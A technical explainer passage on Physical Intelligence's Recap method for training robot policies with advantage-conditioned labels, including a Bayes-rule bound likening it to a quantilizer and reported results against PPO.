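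The Recap method trains a value model to predict how close the robot is to finishing. It then labels each recorded action "good" if the action improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold, and "bad" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the policy receives the "good" label.

With a perfect fit, this has a cap much like a quantilizer's. By Bayes' rule,

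π(a | s, good) = π0(a|s) · P(good | s, a) / P(good | s) ≤ π0(a|s) / P(good | s),

where π0 is the mixture of behavior in the training data. If 30 percent of that behavior in some state has the good label, no action becomes more than 3.3 times as likely. But the threshold is set for a whole task, so in a state where only 1 percent of actions qualify, the factor can reach 100. The network also only approximates this distribution, and without likelihoods the developers can't easily check by how much it errs. The mixture itself shifts as each round adds the robot's own attempts. To limit drift, they restart each round of training from the original pretrained model.

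Physical Intelligence reports that Recap more than doubled the tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In a laundry-folding test, Recap also did better than a version of PPO that replaced the missing likelihood with an estimate based on the flow-matching loss. PPO had to take very small steps to remain stable, so the comparison supports the developers' choice for this kind of model, but it doesn't show how PPO would perform with exact likelihoods. For pi-0.5, Scherer and colleagues used a small Gaussian policy, which let them apply an exact KL penalty without likelihoods from the flow model.
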